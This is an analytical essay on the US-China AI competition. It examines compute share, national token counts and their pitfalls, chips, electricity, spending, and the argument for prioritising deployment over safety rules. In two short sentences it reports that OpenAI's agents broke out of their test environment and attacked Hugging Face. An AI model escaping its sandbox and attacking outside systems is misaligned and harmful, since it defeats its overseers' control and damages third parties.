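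Beijing has the means to enforce a change of direction. It brought the technology billionaire Jack Ma and other entrepreneurs under control starting in 2020, and The Freedom Frequency says the Chinese state can concentrate resources on monumental tasks. It could also draw on DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies that already employ people who know how to train models near the frontier. Chips would be the difficulty. The Freedom Frequency estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen times. An order to pursue AGI could pool the chips that Chinese companies now use separately, taking them away from the services those companies sell, but it could not quickly produce more of them.

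## Industrial capacity and token volume as measures of who is ahead

If winning means that the world runs on American technology, the government needs a way to measure how much of the world does. Trump's advisers proposed two measures in 2025. David Sacks suggested one, the American share of global compute, in June at an Amazon cloud conference in Washington. If in five years "American technology is, say, 80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view," he said, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

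Sriram Krishnan proposed the other measure in September. "The metric is market share," he said, and he suggested that one way to track it might be to count the tokens each country's technology processes. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* called this idea aspirational, mainly because use of the Chinese stack is hard to measure. That same month, Krishnan said the world should use "our stack, our chips, our models", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The think tank CSIS has since named a foreign policy proposal "tokenpolitik".

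Sacks also wanted a "large compute differential" between the United States and China, which can conflict with the goal of increasing American technology's share of world compute. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese company, that share grows but the differential shrinks. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei argued that chips sold to China help improve Chinese models, which then compete with American ones for market share. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and so slow its progress.

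The United States had also probably met Sacks's 80% standard for winning two months before he set it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of each layer of the AI stack, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that in April 2025 the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. If nearly all the chips outside China were American designs, American technology already accounted for about 85% of the world's AI compute, before counting the Nvidia chips inside China.

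### From electricity to tokens

A data centre draws power from the grid or from its own generators. Cooling and voltage conversion use some of it, and most of the rest goes to the chips. To write one token, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses for that token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. The chips then add the new token to the text and start again.

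Operators save energy by processing many users' requests together, so the chips can read the model's weights from memory once for the whole group. Processing a prompt takes less energy per token than generating an answer, because the chips can handle all of the prompt's tokens in parallel.

A one-gigawatt supply delivers a billion joules per second, or 8.64 × 10¹³ joules a day. That is enough for about 86 trillion tokens at one joule per token, or 864 trillion at a tenth of a joule per token.

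Both energy figures are assumptions, but Chinese prices allow a rough check. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (ECNS, 2026) reports that China earns about 0.5 yuan ($0.07) per kilowatt-hour of exported electricity, and cites industry estimates that selling the same energy as AI processing could multiply its value by up to 22. At that upper limit, a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) would bring in about $1.54. DeepSeek charges $0.42 per million output tokens for its V3.2 model, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026). At that price, $1.54 buys about 3.7 million tokens, which implies roughly one joule per token. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Moonshot charge $2 to $3 per million, according to DigitalToday, which implies five to seven joules per token.

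On those numbers, a gigawatt supplied for a day would produce between 12 trillion and 86 trillion tokens. This estimate is based on energy use inferred from prices, so it could easily be wrong by several times. Tokens that a model only reads should also take less energy than the price of written tokens suggests. Still, one joule per token is at least a reasonable order of magnitude.

### China's official count

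In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said that the country's daily token use had passed 140 trillion, up from 100 billion in early 2024. That volume would need about 1.6 gigawatts of continuous power at one joule per token, 0.16 gigawatts at a tenth of a joule, and about 11 gigawatts at seven joules. China has recently added roughly 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, by Rhodium Group's count, so even 11 gigawatts would be a small load for its grid.

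Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that no independent data was immediately available to verify Liu's figures. The figures are consistent with the administration's own annual total. That total, reported in People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), averages about 58 trillion a day, which is plausible if use climbed to 100 trillion a day by December.

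Most of the 140 trillion tokens appear to come from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which disclosed in April that its Doubao models were processing over 120 trillion tokens a day. Yang, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, attributes this mainly to AI-generated video, because a single clip can use tens of millions of tokens. He concludes that the growth is concentrated in one company and one popular kind of content, which does not fit the usual story of Chinese industries all taking up AI together.

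Later figures are harder to reconcile. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put average use in June 2026 at about 500 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives the same total. But ByteDance's figure had risen only to 180 trillion by June, according to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. If the March and June national totals cover the same things, use outside ByteDance rose from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in three months. A surge in AI agents could account for some of that, but a change in what officials count would more easily explain a sixteenfold rise. In August, the state news agency Xinhua still gave the current level as "more than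 140 trillion" in *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026).

### Electricity and chips

Sacks named electricity as the one area where China has an advantage. He said the American grid had been "more or less flat" for a decade while China had doubled its own. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. However, Huawei's flagship AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system to do the same amount of computing. Adjusting for this, Rhodium Group equates the 280 gigawatts to about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres. In the earlier example, a gigawatt that yields 86 trillion tokens a day on Nvidia's machines would yield about 35 trillion on Huawei's.

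Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks Americans worry too much about the Chinese grid. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and China has less per person. Cheap power helps China run its inefficient chips, but she thinks it cannot make up for the country's lack of advanced ones.

Rhodium Group agrees that electricity is not what limits Chinese AI, but it finds that energy supply and transmission are the main constraints on new data centres in the United States and allied countries. Qian's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that China will use its power stations to overtake the United States. The American power shortage still matters, because the United States has chips that need the electricity.

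China is far behind in chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for theirs, which are at least a generation older. Rhodium Group calculates that China could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025.

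Even the low Chinese estimate may be hard to reach, because AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of that market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States bans sales of this memory to China. A Chinese company, CXMT, planned to mass-produce an older type in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to deliver unproven. Much of the "American" lead in chips also belongs to Taiwan and South Korea.

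### Installed compute and spending

China's industry ministry said the country had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Manufacturers can give the same chip a much higher rating when it works with less precise numbers, so comparing the Chinese total with an American one requires knowing the precision used for each.

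Independent estimates of the American lead vary too. Epoch AI's shares for April 2025 imply that the United States had five times as much compute as China, while more recent estimates by The Freedom Frequency and 80,000 Hours put the ratio at seven and sixteen. The true ratio is uncertain, but all three put the United States far ahead. By the end of March 2026 China had 47 AI computing centres of the 10,000-chip class, according to Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). That comes to 470,000 chips if each centre holds 10,000, though some may hold many more. By comparison, Krishnan said in September 2025 that Elon Musk alone planned to have a million Blackwell chips running by early 2026.

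In 2022 and 2023, American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones. By 2025 they spent ten times as much, Rhodium Group finds. *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (The Standard, 2026) cites a projection that Chinese technology companies will invest nearly 600 billion yuan, or about $90 billion, in AI in 2026. In May, Google alone planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects that year, Fortune (2026) reported.

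Spending measures effort, and companies can overspend. Google's parent company, Alphabet, put $51.4 billion into capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and ended it with a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Its shares fell almost 9% in after-hours trading. A ten-to-one spending advantage also doesn't produce a proportional lead in model performance. Chinese developers narrowed the performance gap while the spending gap doubled. Rhodium Group attributes their progress to better algorithms, distillation of American models, smuggling and loopholes in the chip controls.

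### Talent and data

Qian is equally sceptical of two other supposed Chinese advantages. Some well-known researchers have returned from the United States, including the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have fewer chips to test ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

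The figures on returning researchers are limited evidence about people who trained in China and never left, and Qian mentions that many cite DeepSeek as proof that China can develop talent at home. DeepSeek's small staff can also be a sign of strength as well as weakness, since a company that stays near the frontier with so few people must be using them well.

Qian disputes the common argument that China's surveillance and huge internet companies give its AI developers more data to train on. She says most of a model's initial training uses text from the open web, which American and Chinese developers can both use. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outside programs from collecting their content. Companies are also putting more of their computing into later training, in which a model practises specialised tasks. She cites an estimate by the research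 firm SemiAnalysis that this stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Surveillance footage is of little use for this training, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data for it.

### Tokens by company and by marketplace

The United States has no official counterpart to China's national token count, so comparisons have to rely on company announcements. The largest American figure comes from Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), which put the company's total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day, up sevenfold in a year. Roughly a quarter of that volume, about 19 billion tokens a minute, came from outside developers who pay to use Google's models through an application programming interface (API). Much of the rest comes from Google's own products, including search, where users may get an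 AI answer without asking for one. By October, API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to a figure Yang cites, but that number is too old to compare with 2026 figures. People often fill such gaps with guesses. In *Beyond a Trillion*, the investor Tunguz (2025) put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 10 trillion tokens a day and labelled the numbers "Estimates from thin air!" He also calculated that Google processed 574 times as many tokens as Microsoft's Foundry service. Microsoft had reported 50 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1.7 trillion a day, but Tunguz treated the 1.7 trillion as a monthly figure and divided it by 30 again. The correct ratio is about 20. Mistakes of this size are easy to miss because people who quote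 token counts rarely know what a plausible figure would be.

The claim that China has overtaken the United States is based mostly on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use more than 400 models. In the week from 30 March to 5 April 2026, OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens. Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion and American models for 3.03 trillion. The other 11 trillion are in neither figure, perhaps because the comparison covered only the most popular models. Xinhua reported that by 26 July Chinese models had led for 13 weeks in a row and held the top five places.

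### Why token counts mislead

Companies split text into tokens with different programs, called tokenizers, so the same paragraph might be 100 tokens at one company and 130 at another. A tokenizer built mainly from English text also tends to split other languages into smaller pieces. If a company switches to a tokenizer that produces smaller pieces, its token count rises even if its customers ask for the same work.

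Tokens also differ in how much computing they take. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. At two operations per active parameter, a token from a model with 800 billion active parameters takes 20 times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 40 billion. Counting tokens equally therefore makes the country with smaller models look stronger than measuring computation would.

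The number of tokens per task varies even more. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and operators usually count these tokens too. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve an algebra problem adds ten times as much to the total as one that needs 1,000. The longer reasoning sometimes improves the answer, but the tokens are counted either way. Agents use even more, because at each step they may reread everything they have done so far. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token file at each of 50 steps adds 5 million tokens to the total. DigitalToday, citing the Financial Times, reports that a chatbot uses 30,000 tokens to summarize *Hamlet*, while an agent can use up to 20 million on a basic coding task.

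Low prices encourage people to use more tokens because they have less reason to be careful with them. A developer in Hong Kong told the Financial Times that he would spend $900 a day if he used only Anthropic's Claude, but that he had cut this to $50 by moving 80% of his work to Moonshot's Kimi.

Weighting tokens by price can reverse the ranking. The Chinese academy's report found that typical models from outside China cost about 8.7 times as much as Chinese ones. If that ratio held on OpenRouter in the first week of April, customers spent about twice as much on American models as on Chinese ones, despite buying less than a quarter as many tokens. This is only an illustration, because the academy averaged list prices and OpenRouter's customers choose their own mix of models. Low prices also don't fully explain the growth in use of Chinese models, which continued even as their prices roughly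 doubled between late 2025 and 2026.

OpenRouter's data is not representative of AI use worldwide, because its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, and programming makes up more than half of their use. The data leaves out a large company's use of OpenAI models under a direct contract, for example, or a student's use of ChatGPT. The marketplace is also small, with 27 trillion tokens a week, less than 4% of Google's volume. Its figures track where a model comes from rather than who uses it, and OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, has said that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies".

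Token counts also leave out open-weight models that a bank or hospital runs on its own machines, because outsiders can't see how many tokens those models process. Yang thinks this private use in Chinese companies may matter more than anything in the public rankings. Downloads are only a rough indication of its scale, since someone may download a model and never run it, or serve a million customers from a single copy. In 2025 Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That was 41% of the total, compared with 31% for American models.

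These problems would exist even if everyone reported honestly and nobody cared about the result. Yang adds Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said he would be very unhappy if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used only $5,000 worth of tokens, which gives engineers a reason to use tokens even when they don't help. Yang also describes shopping sites where AI bots haggle with each other, using tokens without producing any real business.

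Governments could also inflate token counts cheaply. China's official count for March 2026 was 140 trillion tokens a day. At DeepSeek's listed price, that many output tokens cost about $59 million. China could have doubled its count by spending that much a day, or less if it ran its own chips, to have models write text that nobody would read. There is no evidence that it has done this, but both governments would have a reason to inflate their counts if Washington announced that the country with the most tokens wins.

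### Who gets credit for a token

Suppose a German engineering firm translates its repair manuals with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, running on Nvidia chips in a Frankfurt server rented from an American cloud company. Each translated page adds a few hundred tokens to the world total. One could credit those tokens to China for the model, to the United States for the chips and cloud service, or to Germany for the user and the server's location.

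| What decides who gets the credit | Country |
|---|---|
| Designer of the chips | United States |
| Owner of the data centre | United States |
| Location of the data centre | Germany |
| Developer of the model | China |
| Customer | Germany |

This is a win for the United States on Sacks's measure, because American technology supplies the compute. Krishnan wanted the world to use both American chips and American models, but here the firm uses American chips to run a Chinese model. If the firm had used Qwen through OpenRouter, the rankings would have counted its tokens for China. An analyst who added up figures from the marketplace, the cloud company and the model developer could count the same token three times.

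Tracing the payments gives yet another result. The German firm pays the American cloud company, which has already paid Nvidia, and Nvidia has paid manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea. Alibaba may get nothing if its licence lets anyone use the model for free, although Rhodium Group notes that some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to sign separate agreements.

Such mixtures are already common. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending after several changes, including sending its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default. A Chinese company that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips adds to both American technology's share of compute and China's token count. Anyone who reports national token shares should therefore state which of these rules they used, and it would be better to publish separate shares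 for chips, clouds and models than to add them together.

### Economic reach, capability and safety

Despite their faults, these numbers are informative about economic reach. The OpenRouter rankings and Hugging Face downloads are good evidence that developers who are free to choose use cheap Chinese models for a lot of work. Figures on chips and spending show that only the United States and its allies can currently supply AI to the rest of the world at scale. China's shortage of capacity already affects customers. In February 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu could not meet demand for its GLM-5 model, and its service was disrupted. Its shares fell 22% in a day after it apologised and raised its prices.

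An app can have many users and still bring in little revenue. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) relays a report that the Doubao app, with more than 200 million daily users, took in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day.

Token volume is a poor guide to capability. ByteDance reported 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, compared with Google's 105 trillion in May. Yet every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models remain months behind. Installed compute is more relevant because a company can use the same chips to serve customers, train a better model or test research ideas. But it only measures what a company could do with its chips, and a company with many chips may use most of them for generating videos.

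None of these measures contains any information about safety. A model's tokens count the same whether testers spent a year looking for dangerous behaviour in it or its developer released it untested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They ran on an American model, so the tokens they processed during the attack would have counted in America's favour on a measure of token volume.

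## The case for putting deployment and scale before safety research

Officials who track data centres and market share may still care about safety. Many of them think that building and selling AI quickly should come first, and that safety research can follow as problems appear. This research covers how to test AI systems, understand what goes on inside them and keep them doing what people intend.

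Advocates have made this argument in pieces, in speeches, posts and testimony. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries gain power from it by using it widely.
2. AGI is not imminent, so drastic measures against its risks can wait.
3. Customers who adopt one supplier's AI early tend to stay with that supplier and its technical standards.
4. Safety rules slow American companies down, and the lead over China is too small to allow that.
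5. American dominance is itself the best protection against the dangers of AI.

The premises are not entirely consistent. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread, for example, it is hard to see why a safety check of a few weeks would set the United States back much.

### National power from wide use

The best support for the idea that wide use matters most comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he thinks industrial revolutions change which country is strongest more through general-purpose technologies such as electricity than through temporary monopoly profits from the newest industries, which is a common explanation. General-purpose technologies can improve almost every industry, but only after firms reorganise their work around them, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology best through its own economy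 gains most, and to do that it needs many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering skills across American industry. A century later, Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where businesses used computers more widely.

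Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave senators much the same history in May 2025. In *Winning the AI race*, he argued that the countries that benefit most from a technology are often not the ones that invented it. He asked for a better electricity grid and more training, and estimated that the United States would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. Microsoft would benefit from such a policy because it sells the cloud services the policy would spread, but the request does follow from the theory.

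Ding's theory gives much less support to world market share as a measure of victory, because its mechanism works through use of the technology at home. A Kenyan bank that uses an American model pays an American company, but it does not make any factory in Ohio more productive.

It also explains which countries become rich and strong, but not how much harm the technology does along the way. Safety work on electricity developed alongside its use. American insurers were paying for fires started by bad wiring, so in 1894 they backed a Chicago laboratory to test electrical equipment. People could learn from those fires because each one burned down only a building or a few streets. Advocates of putting deployment first assume that AI accidents will also be small enough to learn from.

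### How far away AGI is

Krishnan's statement that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong" came after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people. David Sacks gave fuller reasons that month in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialities. Pessimists, he said, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) adds his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

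This was a fair description of the competition in 2025, when no company had a clear lead. But five companies with similar models can all have dangerous ones, so we can infer little from the clustering of scores about how soon AI will become dangerous.

In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) objected to Krishnan's reading of GPT-5. He argued that the model was about as good as earlier trends predicted, and that the step from GPT-4 looked small because OpenAI had released several models in between. He thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but argued that governments need to plan further ahead. He compared Krishnan's reasoning to hearing a warning in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was growing, then concluding in 1911 that the danger had passed.

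Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on the same post, is more confident than ever that language models will not become AGI, but he still gives about a 20% probability to a group of scenarios in which they transform the world or kill everyone. So someone can agree with Krishnan about AGI and still disagree with him about what to do.

Events in 2026 weakened Krishnan's position within the administration. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws in software that it worried Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Sacks, who had given up his White House post in March, persuaded Trump to delay signing an order asking companies to let the government examine powerful new models before release. Trump signed it in June, the same month Krishnan left.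 The final version gives the government access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier plan. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Advisor Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026) notes that testing is voluntary and that the White House ruled out any licensing requirement.

By September, Amodei was citing AI's role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. None of this proves that AGI is close, but the claim that events have refuted the idea is no longer plausible. People also didn't need to agree that Mythos was AGI to be alarmed by it.

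Even if AGI is far off, that would justify delaying only some things. A legislature may do well to hold off on detailed rules for systems that nobody has built yet, because it would probably regulate the wrong features. But if it takes 15 years to learn how to control a very capable AI system, and such systems are 15 years away, research on controlling them needs to start now.

### Early adoption and technical standards

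Smith also told the senators that the "fastest first mover" would probably win the contest to spread AI abroad. He gave the example of telecommunications, where Western companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia set the international standards. Huawei, with Chinese subsidies, then sold so much equipment in developing countries that it became the backbone of many national networks. Smith said China was starting to offer those countries subsidised chips and local data centres, and he expected a country that standardised on a Chinese AI platform to keep relying on it.

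The example supports only half of his conclusion. Huawei's equipment has been expensive to remove, and Congress has provided about $5 billion to help small American carriers replace it and other Chinese gear. But the Western companies moved first and lost their customers to a cheaper competitor. Arbel and Tokson point out that many people switch easily between AI models, which is another reason to doubt that an early lead in sales would last.

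The AI Action Plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". A dominant supplier can influence standards for how programs connect to models, much as Microsoft once influenced the format of office documents. But it will spread standards for testing whether a model is safe only if it has them and customers or governments insist on them.

### What safety rules would cost

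At Davos in January 2026, Sacks worried that America could lose the race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). His number is close to the number of state AI bills introduced in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants one national standard, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

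In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The danger depends on how much delay the rules would cause, though any delay sounds dangerous when the lead is that short.

The blogger Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* covers only rules aimed at catastrophes, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By his account, these bills ask the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. If a model could, its developer has to tell the government.

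Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He supposes the same work would cost OpenAI $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real cost to about 1%. He adds another 1% for a possible next round of rules, including outside audits and location checks on chips.

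Alexander also assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. The rules would then reduce the largest model an American company could train from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If the time gained depends on the logarithm of compute, a 2% increase in costs shortens the lead by less than 1%, or about two days of Sacks's six to nine months.

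Alexander considers whether he might be wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% increase would use up about 4% of the lead. Ten burdens of that size would use up about 40%, so opponents of regulation have some reason to worry about rules piling up. He replies that people who care about gaps of this size should care far more about chips. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about twofold. Sacks has opposed safety rules while working to loosen the chip controls.

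The estimate has weak points. Alexander is sympathetic to the safety movement, his figure of 1% comes from unnamed people, and the cost of training GPT-6 was a forecast. Money is also a poor measure of delay. A rule that kept a finished model off the market for 30 days would use up between a ninth and a sixth of a lead of six to nine months if the company did no other work in the meantime. But the company could keep using the model internally and training the next one, so it would lose sales more than progress. Alexander's figure also covers only modest rules about disclosure and testing, not the deliberate slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026, which would cause a much longer delay.

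Alexander agrees with the deregulators about another kind of rule, the kind that applies to organisations using AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required schools, hospitals and businesses that made decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminated. He thinks such duties discourage small organisations from using AI, and he expects China to compete hardest on AI use. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, similarly says that conflicting state requirements weigh most heavily on small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states.

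So the premise is strongest for rules that apply to thousands of ordinary AI users, and weakest for rules about catastrophic risk, which apply to a handful of very rich companies. Some catastrophic-risk rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and the likely thieves include Chinese spies.

### American dominance as protection

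American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that dominance is a form of security. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, co-founded the consultancy. The paper warns that Beijing could come to control other countries' key networks and standards. It also presents Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to break into American infrastructure, as an example of attacks with AI, although public accounts describe stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

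A better version of the argument is about who can regulate the developers. Companies that build frontier models in California have to answer to American courts, journalists and voters. If the best models came from Shenzhen, their developers could ignore any safety law Congress passed.

That is a good reason to want frontier AI companies in the United States. But having them there protects Americans only if the government uses its authority, and the people who favour dominance mostly want light regulation. American Global Strategies accepts that regulation will be important but says it should not come at the expense of innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast, Krishnan told an audience in September 2025 that testing standards needed government oversight, but he also compared AI to the internet of the 1990s and warned against heavy rules. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large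 a lead would be enough, so supporters of dominance may never decide that it is time for stricter rules.

Dominance also protects against other countries rather than against AI itself. OpenAI was ahead of its Chinese rivals when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The AI Action Plan and the pressure on state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned much of this reasoning into policy. Krishnan summarised it as building infrastructure, giving American model companies the resources to innovate, and getting the world to use American technology. The White House promised faster permits for data centres and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. The plan also contains a short section on safety research, covering interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control and robustness, but the administration gave this research far less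 attention than construction and exports.

Its campaign against state AI laws has gone less well. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore void. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

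Colorado gave way in May 2026, when its governor signed a milder law based on notifying people about AI decisions. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan House proposal to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). As introduced in July, the act covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It would stop states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects that state laws on catastrophic risk cover. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed such a law, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

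Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Governors of both parties took a middle position on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want Washington to oversee national and international risks and states to keep control over AI use in areas they already regulate.

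### The export programme and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program applies the early-adoption premise to foreign trade. Under a 2025 executive order, the Commerce Department promotes complete packages of American AI to foreign governments and companies. The administration has since renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, using "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists the five layers of a full package: hardware, systems for handling data, models, security measures, and applications for particular industries. Selected groups get faster review of export licences, access to federal financing, and help from American diplomats.

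Industry groups submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. On 16 November the department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Salesforce was one of the companies chosen (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Selected consortia are not given a contract and still have to find buyers. A second route, which opened on 30 November, lets companies form a group for a single deal and supply only the layers it needs.

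The aim is to persuade foreign buyers to choose American companies over Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that these suppliers have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. On the day the government named the consortia, however, the Commerce Department also tightened licensing for advanced chips in overseas data centres that might rent large amounts of compute to companies in restricted countries.

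Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to build secure AI supply chains with allies. In August 2026 the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). This is fairly traditional industrial policy, and it makes sense for a country that depends on Taiwan and South Korea for its best chips and memory.

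It is unclear how much the export programme changes. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If Microsoft was already going to build a data centre somewhere, government approval does not add to American power.

### "Tokenpolitik"

The fullest statement of the strategy is CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, a 2026 essay by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan. The essay argues that tokens will drive economic growth and alter the military balance, and that the great power that generates them most effectively will hold the "commanding heights" of a new international system. It says China supports its companies at every layer of the stack, citing a $295 billion spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, while the United States has many useful programmes but no strategy connecting them.

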